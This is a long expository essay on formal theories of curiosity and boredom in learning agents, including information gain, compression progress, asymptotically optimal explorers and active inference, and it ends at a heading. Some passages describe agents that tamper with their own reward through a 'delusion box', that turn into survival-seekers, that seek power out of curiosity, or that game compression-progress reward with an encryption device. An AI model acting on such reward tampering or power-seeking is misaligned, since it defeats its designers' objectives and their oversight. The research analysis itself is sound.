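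This made only a small difference to how much of the maze the agents saw. In the second version, where the agents had to learn the contents of every tile separately, all three explored more, and the information-seeker explored the most by a wide margin. In one run it came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and by step 440 had discovered over 90% of the maze. It was also still learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of what the tile did.

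A random dispenser is a mild form of the trap. Aslanides and colleagues also describe a tile that emits one of a very large number of observations at random. Each observation is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring, so an agent that seeks surprise never leaves. Television static has the same property, and Orseau acknowledged in the interview that his 2011 agent might watch it forever. He, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced the information-gain utility to fix this, and their *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) shows that the resulting agent does not treat noise as information.

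So information gain handles the television correctly, but the way the agent leaves the dispenser is not much like boredom. Once the agent has learned everything, each action has an expected gain of zero, and the program picks one at random. If it instead broke ties by alphabetical order, as Ring and Orseau's agents do, an information-seeker with nothing left to learn could repeat one action forever. Information gain gives the agent a reason to leave only if there is something to learn elsewhere.

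### Can a knowledge-seeker fool itself?

An agent that seeks a high reward might tamper with whatever measures the reward. Ring and Orseau examine this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world and passes incoming observations through any program the agent gives it.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. By their calculation, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will do this once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly in effect chooses the dark room, because it programs the box to show something predictable and no longer observes the world.

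Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use" the box. The agent wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing from the output, and while the box is running it cannot see the more complex world behind it. In the interview, Orseau suggests that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. The agent's utility gives no value to a trap where all actions lead to the same observation, because there is nothing to learn inside it. Orseau notes that if knowledge instead meant being able to predict every possible future, an agent could get it by jumping into such a trap.

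The argument is weaker than it may sound. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their claims without fully proving them, and they use the square utility in deterministic environments. An agent that seeks surprise could use a random number generator in its box to make its own television snow, and Orseau concedes that watching it might well be called self-delusion. The intuition that nobody can teach themselves what they already know fits information gain better than it fits the utility in the original paper.

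Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive, since it has unlimited reward as long as it exists. A knowledge-seeker has to survive in order to learn, but survival alone gives it no utility.

### Why the drive fades

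An agent that sought surprise could go on for ever, but there is only so much information to gain. Let Hₜ be the entropy of the agent's beliefs after t observations. The expected information gain of an observation is the expected fall in entropy, so the total over T observations is

(H₀ − E[H₁]) + (E[H₁] − E[H₂]) + … + (E[H_T₋₁] − E[H_T]) = H₀ − E[H_T]

All the intermediate terms cancel. Entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀, the entropy of the prior, whatever the agent does and however long it runs.

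In the first version of the grid, the dispenser could be on any of 100 tiles, and the prior has an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. This is the most information the agent can expect to gain from the whole maze. A surprise-seeker standing on the dispenser expects to collect more than 6.64 bits of surprise in nine steps.

The decline is often gradual. For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the expected gain falls from 0.31 bits on the first toss to 0.24, 0.17 and 0.11 on the next three. The bound also limits the number of very interesting observations. With 6.64 bits available, the agent will make, on average, at most 66 observations with an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more.

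All of these are averages over what the agent believes possible, and an agent can learn more than the average in a particular life. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a coin is fair rather than two-headed has a prior entropy of 0.011 bits. If it turns out to be two-headed, she will eventually gain nearly 10 bits. An agent can keep learning for a long time if the truth is something it thought very unlikely, but even then the expected total gain is at most the prior entropy divided by the probability it gave to the truth.

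With infinitely many hypotheses, the entropy of the prior can be infinite, and then the bound sets no limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids this by making the prior probability of an environment proportional to 2^(−K(1 + ε)), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment and ε is a small positive number. The ε makes the prior fall fast enough as K grows to keep the entropy finite.

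So an ideal information-seeker eventually loses interest in everything once it knows the rule that generates its world, even if that world never repeats itself. A learner with limited computing power can keep finding patterns long after that. The ideal seeker loses interest only because it keeps exploring. An agent that stands on its dispenser and never presses the switch still has one full bit of information to learn about the lamp, however long it stays there.

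### Exploring in bursts

In bandit problems, an agent can stop exploring while it is still wrong. AIXI has the same weakness, and two later agents use information gain to correct it. They pursue reward most of the time and explore when they expect to learn enough. Because the supply of information is limited, the share of time they spend exploring shrinks toward zero.

At each decision, Lattimore's agent BayesExp calculates the most information it could gain by exploring and compares this with a threshold that falls towards zero over time. If the possible gain is above the threshold, the agent seeks only information for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes a single step towards reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a burst of exploration lasts 299 steps when the threshold is 0.05 and 459 steps when it is 0.01. Bursts get longer as the threshold falls, but they take up a shrinking share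 of the agent's time.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to zero with probability 1. If one lever gives a reward two-thirds of the time and another gives one a third of the time, the weak property allows occasional long runs on the worse lever, as long as these become a negligible share of all pulls. The strong property requires the probability of pulling the worse lever to go to zero.

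Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper introduced the first agent with the strong property in all computable environments, which they call Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At every step of an expedition, the probability of following it is

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

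where η is a constant. The first term limits the probability to 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for a two-step one and 1/36 for a three-step one, and keeps the total over all expeditions from exceeding 1. Inq does not commit itself to finishing. To complete a three-step expedition it has to choose to continue at each step, which happens at most once in 46,656 attempts. This looks wasteful, but an agent that always finished its long expeditions would keep having periods of low reward, and so would lose the strong property.

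The proof uses the entropy bound to show that the expected information gain from any kind of expedition tends to zero. If the gain stayed above a fixed level for ever, Inq would complete infinitely many expeditions and gain infinite information, which the bound rules out. As the gain tends to zero, so does the probability of exploring. By then Inq can predict the results of any course of action over a fixed number of steps, so it can choose the best. The proof assumes that the agent does not become more far-sighted over time. No computer could run Inq in full, but in grid experiments an approximate version did about as well as BayesExp. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, both did better than Thompson sampling, which picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

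Cohen and colleagues compare Inq to a person who gets distracted by something worth finding out, even though they don't see what use it will be. Inq's behavior is closer to ordinary interest than that of the other agents so far, because it has other things to do and the probability that it leaves them is proportional to how much it expects to learn, up to a limit.

### When every possibility must be tried

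In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) then proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. The theorem relies on what they call the No Heaven assumption, which is that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1, so the agent cannot keep getting near-maximal rewards forever.

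An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation recurs infinitely often and one computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps from any such situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent regularly finds itself on a cliff edge and has jumped only n times. Some computable environment matches the true one until the agent jumps again, then gives maximal reward for ever. If the agent never jumps again, its experience is the same in both environments, but in the second it keeps missing a value of 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it must therefore jump infinitely often. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%, and its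 chance of surviving for ever is zero.

The agent's destruction is one such event. If the agent is never destroyed, its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, since the theorem covers any event. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents such as BayesExp. For them, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a positive share of the agent's time.

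Despite the paper's title, the result is about agents guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every computable environment, however improbable, and not about curiosity as such. Such an agent has to keep testing absurd possibilities, whatever its motive for exploring. UCB1 keeps returning to bad options for a similar reason, which does little harm when the options are slot machines. A pure information-seeker has no such guarantee about reward, and Orseau and colleagues show that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But it can only avoid traps that it has some reason to expect.

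The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI weights improbable rewards by their probability. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the rewards never start. Trying the second action at the beginning raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the rewards will never start rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up, even though the rewards might have started one step later. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

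The theorem also does not specify how soon destruction would occur. Suppose that at step t an agent has a 1/t probability of trying a plan that carries a 1% risk of destroying it. The agent would make about 14 attempts in its first million steps. Reaching a 50% chance of destruction would take 69 attempts, or around 10³⁰ steps.

### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond to their own theorem with an agent called Mentee, which has a weaker guarantee than optimality. Mentee pursues reward by its own judgement, but hands control to a mentor when it explores. It is uncertain about its environment and the mentor's behaviour, and the more it expects to learn about them by following the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its priors over both have finite entropy, so the probability of handing over control tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at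 least as high as the mentor's, and can be higher.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gives −30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

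This protects the agent only from its own exploration. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. It also depends on having a trustworthy mentor. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent who arranges a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

### Hypotheses in which the world ends

A knowledge-seeking agent can also misjudge the value of its actions when its life may end. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that produce a few observations and then stop. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely hypotheses. Action A produces an observation only 10% of the time, but the observation reveals which hypothesis is true. Action B produces an observation 50% of the time, but the observation is the same under both hypotheses. If the agent applies the Shannon formula directly to these probabilities,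 which add up to less than 1, A is worth 0.432 bits and B is worth 0.5, so it chooses the action that teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this by making A worth 1 bit and B worth 0.

How to treat the missing probability depends on what it means. Wyeth and Hutter, whose general class of utility functions covers Orseau's square and Shannon agents, compare two interpretations. The first treats it as the chance that the agent dies, which requires assigning a utility to histories that stop. The second treats it as ignorance about what comes next, and here they study a cautious agent that assumes the worst continuation. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. The choice matters for a knowledge-seeker because an agent that counts what it has already learned as a permanent gain will take risks with its future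 that a more cautious agent would refuse.

### Empowerment

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) instead propose empowerment as the source of an ideal agent's curiosity. Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's next few actions and the state they lead to, or the maximum number of bits that could be learned about the actions from that state. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach with those actions. On an open tile of the grid, an agent can move in four directions or stand still, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. At the end of a corridor, it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent watching television snow has no empowerment over it, because the agent's actions don't affect the snow.

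Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They add a term to its objective that penalises the difference between its current policy and the optimal one, and show that this term also appears in a standard approximation to empowerment. As the agent learns, the difference shrinks to zero and the approximation rises. They conclude that ideal agents maximise empowerment, and that an agent may therefore seek power out of curiosity, not only because power helps it obtain rewards.

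The derivation does not show that the agent moves to states with more options. In the paper's equation, the approximation equals true empowerment minus the difference between the policies, so reducing the difference only makes the approximation more accurate. To conclude that the agent gains options, the paper relies on the older explanation of power-seeking, that high rewards often require control. The paper includes no experiments.

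Empowerment also differs from curiosity about facts. An agent that knows the whole grid has no information left to gain, but its empowerment on an open tile stays at 2.32 bits. The measure therefore cannot explain why people tire of a game they have mastered. It better explains boredom in the waiting room, where a person can bring about very little and knows it. The number of outcomes within someone's reach reflects the inability that bored people feel better than any measure of what they have left to learn.

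## Interest as the rate of learning

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes a measure of interest for learners with limited computing power. Data interest such a learner for as long as it is getting better at compressing them. An ideal information-seeker gains nothing from a second look at the same data, but people often do gain something because they notice a pattern they had missed.

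Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the data can be recovered exactly, and any regularity in the data helps. For example, Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write and shortens the description of countless observations of falling objects. A learner that predicts its observations better needs fewer bits to record them, because it can encode an observation to which it gave probability P in about −log₂ P bits. This quantity is called the observation's surprise.

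### Four steps

The agent first stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. (Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of experience at about 100,000 bits a second.) It then spends some of its computing time on improving a compressor, for example a neural network that learns to predict one part of the history from another. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent gets a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

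reward = length of history under old compressor − length of history under new compressor

Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the actions that will bring the largest expected total of these rewards.

The old and new compressors have to be compared on the same history. Suppose the agent has compressed its past to 5,000 bits, and then receives 300 more that its compressor cannot shorten. A better compressor reduces the total to 4,900 bits, saving 5,300 − 4,900 = 400. If the agent instead compared 4,900 with the 5,000 it had before the new data arrived, it would count a saving of only 100 bits, and with enough new data it could count real progress as a loss.

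For a fixed piece of data, let L(t) be the number of bits that the learner needs to encode it at time t. Interest is the fall in this number per unit of time:

interest(t) = L(t) − L(t + 1)

Schmidhuber links beauty to having a short description, and interest to that description getting shorter. A face can therefore be both beautiful and boring if the viewer has already found whatever makes it simple.

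One version of the measure also includes running time, so halving the time a program takes counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. A chess player who learns to see in a second what used to take a minute has therefore saved the equivalent of about six bits.

### Three streams of a thousand bits

Suppose a learner studies three streams of 1,000 bits each. One is constant, one is random, and one has a pattern that takes a while to find.

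| Stream | Bits needed at successive steps | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 980, 0, 0, 0 |
| Random | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Patterned | 1,000, 600, 200, 50, 50 | 400, 400, 150, 0 |

The constant stream gives a large saving once to a learner that has never met anything like it. An adult who has sat in dark rooms before would need only 20 bits from the start, and so would save nothing. The random stream never gives a saving, however long the learner studies it. The patterned stream stays interesting for three steps.

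On this account, boredom is zero expected learning progress. It occurs when input is either fully predictable or fully random. Schmidhuber's examples are an agent that always stays in the dark and one that faces a screen of white noise. He also expects an agent to be bored by patterns it could find, but only with more effort than patterns elsewhere.

An agent's total savings on a stream equal the stream's initial compressed length minus its final one, so they are limited, just as an information-seeker's total gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. An agent that compresses the patterned stream from 1,000 bits to 50 saves 950 bits in total. A fast learner makes these savings sooner than a slow one, so it gets bored sooner.

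In Schmidhuber's measure, interest depends on what the observer already knows and can learn. The measure therefore doesn't need the ideal balance between order and complexity that earlier theories of aesthetics looked for in the object itself. Someone who has just heard a song ten times in a row has little left to learn from it, and a song in a wholly unfamiliar style may sound like noise to them. Schmidhuber thinks twelve-tone music bores many listeners because it is too unfamiliar, and appeals more to those who have studied how it works.

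### From prediction error to learning progress

Schmidhuber developed this formula over almost twenty years, and his 2008 paper recounts the earlier versions. In 1990 he rewarded a program in proportion to its errors in predicting what it would observe next. This assumes that the program will learn to reduce its errors wherever they are large. The assumption fails for a fair coin, and the program falls into the noise trap. It also fails for a real pattern that is too hard for the predictor to learn, since the errors stay high there too.

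The 1991 version rewarded improvement in the predictor. A separate network learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise pushes a predictor one way and then the other without changing it much in the long run. The forecasting network could learn this, which removed the program's incentive to stay with the noise.

A change in a neural network has no natural unit. In 1995 Schmidhuber and his co-authors instead rewarded information gain, the divergence of the posterior from the prior. This measures progress in bits and suits environments that involve chance.

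Probabilities over simple statistical hypotheses still miss some regularities. No simple statistical learner can predict the next digit of π better than by guessing, yet a short program computes all the digits. In the 2008 formula, the digits are as boring to a learner as television snow until it discovers the program, which shortens its encoding of them by almost their whole length.

Schmidhuber also argues that designers should build in this drive because real agents have limited time and may seldom receive any reward from outside. An ideal agent such as AIXI would work out for itself when learning is useful, and built-in curiosity spares a real agent that computation. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with the future, and explicitly sets aside cases where curiosity does harm.

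### Estimating progress before making it

The agent has to choose what to study before it has made any progress on it. At the first step, the patterned stream and the random one both take 1,000 bits to encode. No general method finds the shortest program for given data, so the agent can never be sure that what looks like noise is noise. It has to guess from its experience with similar data.

Recent progress is an unreliable guide to future progress. Schmidhuber found the simple geometry behind two of his own drawings after hundreds of failed attempts, and calls the discovery extremely rewarding. An agent that judged the work by its recent compression progress would have given up long before. *Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026) therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress one expects from further engagement. On their account, progress comes in bursts separated by stagnation,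 and a sense of what is interesting is a heuristic for predicting the next burst.

Measuring past progress is difficult as well. To test a new compressor, the agent must run it on the whole history, so the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. The rewards also shrink as the agent learns, and Schmidhuber notes that traditional reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do well with shrinking rewards.

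Researchers therefore use shortcuts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a common one, the model's error on an observation before learning from it minus its error afterwards. But a flexible network can memorise a frame of television static, which lowers its error on that frame without improving its prediction of the next. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research agenda without experiments, avoids this by comparing two successive versions of the model on observations that came after both. The agent then has to wait for those observations before it can measure its progress.

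Difficulty in estimating learning progress can affect which reward works best. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* describes WorldLLM, a system that uses a language model to write and revise hypotheses about its environment. Rewarding prediction error worked best in WorldLLM, and rewarding learning progress did worse because of problems in estimating that progress.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, mostly went back to prediction error for similar reasons. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tried to filter out noise by training their program to infer which action had led from one observation to the next, and measuring its prediction errors only in the features this task required. These features tend to leave out noise that the agent can't affect, but may include noise that it causes, for example by throwing dice. Random network distillation, from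 2018, measures how badly one network predicts the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls with exposure, so it is closer to a measure of novelty than of learning.

### Comparing 24 objectives

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested which of these rewards leads an agent to the most useful experience. Their agents explored without any task and used what they saw to train a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The researchers then set tasks and measured how well an agent could do them using that model.

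The study compared 24 objectives. Nine curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four entropy objectives reward reaching states unlike those the agent has visited before. Eleven competence objectives, including forms of empowerment, reward actions that have distinguishable effects. The tests included 25 tasks of controlling a simulated body, which followed one million steps of exploration. They also included Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, which followed five million steps.

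Many of the agents matched a task-trained agent at controlling bodies from joint sensors, without practicing the task itself. In Craftax, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and agents trained with many of the entropy and competence objectives did no better than random exploration.

Curiosity ranked highest overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all the objectives in six settings on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the ranks of the best four in each family, which gave 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competence. This method somewhat favors curiosity, since its best four came from nine candidates, while the entropy family had only four. They present the summary as descriptive.

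The individual results are less consistent. The next table shows the advantage over learning from scratch after practice on a task, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score, averaged over nine settings.

| Objective | Family | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype-based novelty (Proto-RL) | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | 20.1% |
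| Disagreement among several predictors | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Pathak and colleagues' method | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour novelty (APT) | Entropy | −1.7% |

Plain prediction error did better than its 2017 refinement, and an entropy objective had the highest average of these seven. Only one of the nine curiosity objectives rewards learning progress itself, by comparing the current model's error with that of a lagging copy. The success of these objectives as a group is therefore not evidence that Schmidhuber's formula beats the prediction error it was meant to replace, especially in simulated bodies, where there is little noise to trap an agent rewarded for prediction error.

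The largest gain came from Never Give Up in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score. The 500,000 steps don't include the five million steps of free exploration beforehand, so for a single task it would have been better to practise from the beginning. Exploration becomes worthwhile when the same world model is used for many tasks.

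Never Give Up multiplies two kinds of novelty, one measured within the current episode and the other over the agent's whole life. A place the agent has just visited loses its attraction, then regains some of it in the next episode. Formulas based purely on learning lack this recovery, which is familiar to anyone who has returned to a puzzle the next day.

### Measuring progress without retraining

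Large sequence models offer another way to estimate learning progress. After training on many example worlds, such a model can learn in context, meaning that its predictions about a new world improve as it reads more observations, with no change to its weights. One can measure how much the model learned from an observation by hiding it and seeing how much worse the predictions become. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this measure works as a curiosity reward.

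They took information gain as the ideal and compared three substitutes with it. The first is surprise, and the second is progress on the same observation, meaning how much better the model would predict it after learning from it. The third, their own proposal, is progress on later observations, meaning the total improvement in predicting everything that follows.

The coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed shows how these differ. Before the first toss, the expected rewards in bits are:

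| Reward | Unknown coin | Coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.811 | 1 |
| Progress on the same toss | 0.364 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.311 | 0 |
| Progress on ten later tosses | 0.309 | 0 |
| Progress on one later toss | 0.074 | 0 |

Progress on the same toss overestimates information gain, because the model has already seen the result it is predicting. Progress on later tosses underestimates it, because those tosses would have revealed part of the same information anyway. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that these bounds apply on average whenever the result of an action depends only on the action, on chance and on fixed facts about the world. This condition holds for most series of separate experiments. Progress on later observations approaches information gain as the number of those observations grows.

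They also proved that if one state of the world affects the next, no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment. Suppose a screen shows each random frame twice. The first showing lets the model predict the second perfectly, so a reward for progress in predicting later observations is large for every new frame, even though the agent learns nothing about how the screen works.

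Their experiments tested only the favourable case. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy on some tiles of a checkerboard and clean on others. Agents that sought surprise went to the noisy tiles and ended up knowing less about the function than agents that chose points at random. Their knowledge declined during training even as their reward rose. Agents rewarded for either kind of learning progress did as well as agents trained directly on the final test.

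The other two experiments used Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs, and Alchemy, in which potions transform stones by unknown rules. Without noise, agents that sought surprise did about as well as those that sought progress. The researchers then added noise to both. In Mastermind, they chose one colour and, before scoring each guess, replaced any peg of that colour with a random one. With noise, the agents that sought surprise again did worse than random players, while those that sought progress still did well.

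The method moves the computationally intensive learning to an earlier stage. Someone must first train the sequence model on a range of worlds like the one the agent will meet. That training used random actions, so the model's predictions may be worse on the unusual data a curious agent collects. In-context learning also improves predictions less and less as the context gets longer, so an agent could lose interest because its model had stopped learning, even though there was still plenty to learn.

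### Sampling widely and investigating

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that agents built on language models lack curiosity in his sense. They produce and try many varied ideas but do not choose what to try by how much they expect to learn. The paper argues from how these systems work and contains no experiments.

It lists four requirements for curiosity. An agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep the improvement after the observations have left its context. A fifth applies to open-ended research, where the agent must also come up with its own questions.

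Suppose an agent is studying a new material. It could generate a hundred hypotheses, test them in any order, and keep a list of those that failed. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment and run the most informative experiment.

By this standard, several methods that their inventors call curiosity-driven have the wrong target, because they reward a language model for producing improbable or varied text, which measures how the model writes rather than what it knows about the world. According to the paper, systems such as AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, have achieved outstanding results, but people still supply the problem and the scoring method.

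Language models do learn from their context, as the coloured pegs and potions show, and the paper largely accepts this. But it argues that such learning does not by itself lead an agent to seek informative observations, and that what was learned is lost when the context runs out.

The paper also emphasizes that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so only its input changes. This point is weaker, because an ideal Bayesian agent is also a fixed rule for turning a history into predictions, and no agent learns better from its data. Whether the agent picks actions in order to learn matters more. The paper suggests testing this by offering an agent several actions that are about equally good for its task, seeing whether it prefers the more informative one, and checking that the preference disappears when the curiosity signal is removed. Until someone runs such tests widely, the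 claim about today's agents rests on their published designs.

### An agent that makes its own discoveries

An agent that comes up with its own questions may choose ones that are good only for producing reward. Schmidhuber presented compression progress as a reward at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in a talk covered live by The New Atlantis (2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected during questions that science and art do not maximise this reward. He said the agent would do better to build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data with a secret random key, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key.

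Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key. The output looks random, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the agent sees the key, it can replace the whole stream with the key and a short instruction, which together take a few hundred bits. This saves over 999,000 bits, about a thousand times the saving from the patterned stream. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

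The agent does not get used to this, because even if it knows exactly how the device works, it cannot compress the next stream before it sees the key. To do so, it would have to search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The trick therefore works only on a learner with limited computing power, which is the kind of learner the formula is for. An ideal information-seeker that understood the device would gain nothing from each new key, because it would treat the key as another random draw.

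Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, brought a similar worry about data that only look random into the research literature, and credited it to Rayhawk. One could respond by weighting the savings, so that a bit saved on books or human faces counts for more than a bit saved on the output of a device. This may well work in practice, but someone then has to decide which data matter, and the formula was attractive because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

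Another response is to count only progress on later data, as Csaky does. An old key doesn't help predict a stream that uses a new one, so the original device would give the agent no reward. But the agent could have the device reveal the key before showing the encrypted stream, and the key would then make a million later bits predictable.

Belikov doubts that any reward based on information can avoid such traps on its own. An agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world gains 2.58 bits every time it throws a fair die and looks at the result, so it could go on throwing forever. Belikov compares this to people who get hooked on video games and eventually stop because they have to eat, and proposes giving agents an energy supply that runs down. This limits how long an agent can keep throwing the die at a stretch, but the agent would still return to it each time it replenished its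 energy.

Existing programs might also have difficulty continually generating things to learn. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for behaviour that they could predict only by continuing to learn. The reward measured how much lower an agent's prediction error was than it would be if the agent stopped learning. An agent could increase this reward by constantly changing its own behaviour in learnable ways. Standard deep networks struggled to keep this up, whereas deep networks without nonlinear steps did better as they grew larger. This is a limit of present learning methods, so it does not answer the objection.

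People make discoveries for themselves too. The author of a detective novel hides a simple explanation behind confusing evidence and reveals it at the end, and readers pay for the experience. But few would read a second novel with the same murderer and the same clue, and nobody would read a thousand decrypted pages of zeros. The formula counts each of those pages as a new discovery because each one saves the same number of bits, whereas a person would count only one discovery and find the later pages boring.

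## Weighing information against other goals

People want to learn things, but they also want to eat, sleep and get paid. An agent with both kinds of goal has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### The dark room

Some theorists avoid this problem by giving the brain a single goal. In predictive processing, a family of theories about the mind, that goal is to minimise errors in the brain's predictions. Such a brain should prefer an unchanging dark room, where it can predict everything. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone ask why, on this view, anyone would ever leave.

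Hunger does not fully explain why an agent that minimizes prediction error would leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could easily predict getting hungrier and then dying. If starvation happens as predicted, it produces hardly any prediction error.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston answers that a dark room does surprise people, because they do not expect to be in one. Surprise depends on the agent's model of the world, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well expect to spend a long time in the dark. A person who predicts that they won't stay there can make the prediction true by walking out.

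Sun and Firestone accept that this gets the person out of the room but worry that it could explain anything. One could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stand still. They compare such explanations to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such claims are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing.

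Someone who predicted that they would leave, but is still sitting there, could resolve the mismatch by getting up or, with less effort, by dropping the prediction. The theory could treat some predictions as fixed regardless of evidence, but people on hunger strike seem to revise the prediction that they will eat when hungry.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, the theory of action that Friston and others have developed, turns the idea into a formula. The agent has no separate utility function. Instead it has a second probability distribution over observations, p*(o), which is high for observations that it wants and low for those that it doesn't. It favours the action with the lowest expected free energy:

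G = E[−log₂ p*(o)] − E[information gain]

The first term is a penalty, which is high when the agent expects observations it does not want. The second is the expected information gain about the state of the world.

Suppose an agent in a dark room thinks that sun and rain outside are equally likely. If it stays, it sees darkness and learns nothing. If it goes out, it sees the weather and gains 1 bit. Here are three agents that like sun and rain equally but differ in how much they like the dark:

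| p* for dark, sun, rain | Cost of staying | Cost of going out | G for staying | G for going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

The agent in the first row would go out even if it had no interest in the weather, and the agent in the last row stays in. Only the agent in the middle row goes out to gain information. If the weather never changes, it has nothing more to learn once it is outside. Staying out then has a G of 1.74, so it returns to the dark room and stays there. The information term can keep an agent out of the dark room only while there is something left to learn outside, and after that the agent's choice depends on its preferences alone.

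The formula also fixes how information trades off against preference, since one bit of information makes up for an observation being half as preferred. A designer who wants a less curious agent therefore has to give it sharper preferences. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, use a related formula to explain why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. Chocolate bars differ less in utility than cars do, so variety has more influence on the choice.

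Active inference has no separate quantity for boredom. The agent's push to leave the dark room is the difference in expected free energy (G) between staying and the best alternative. This difference combines the agent's preference against darkness with the lack of anything to learn there.

### Preferences in the form of predictions

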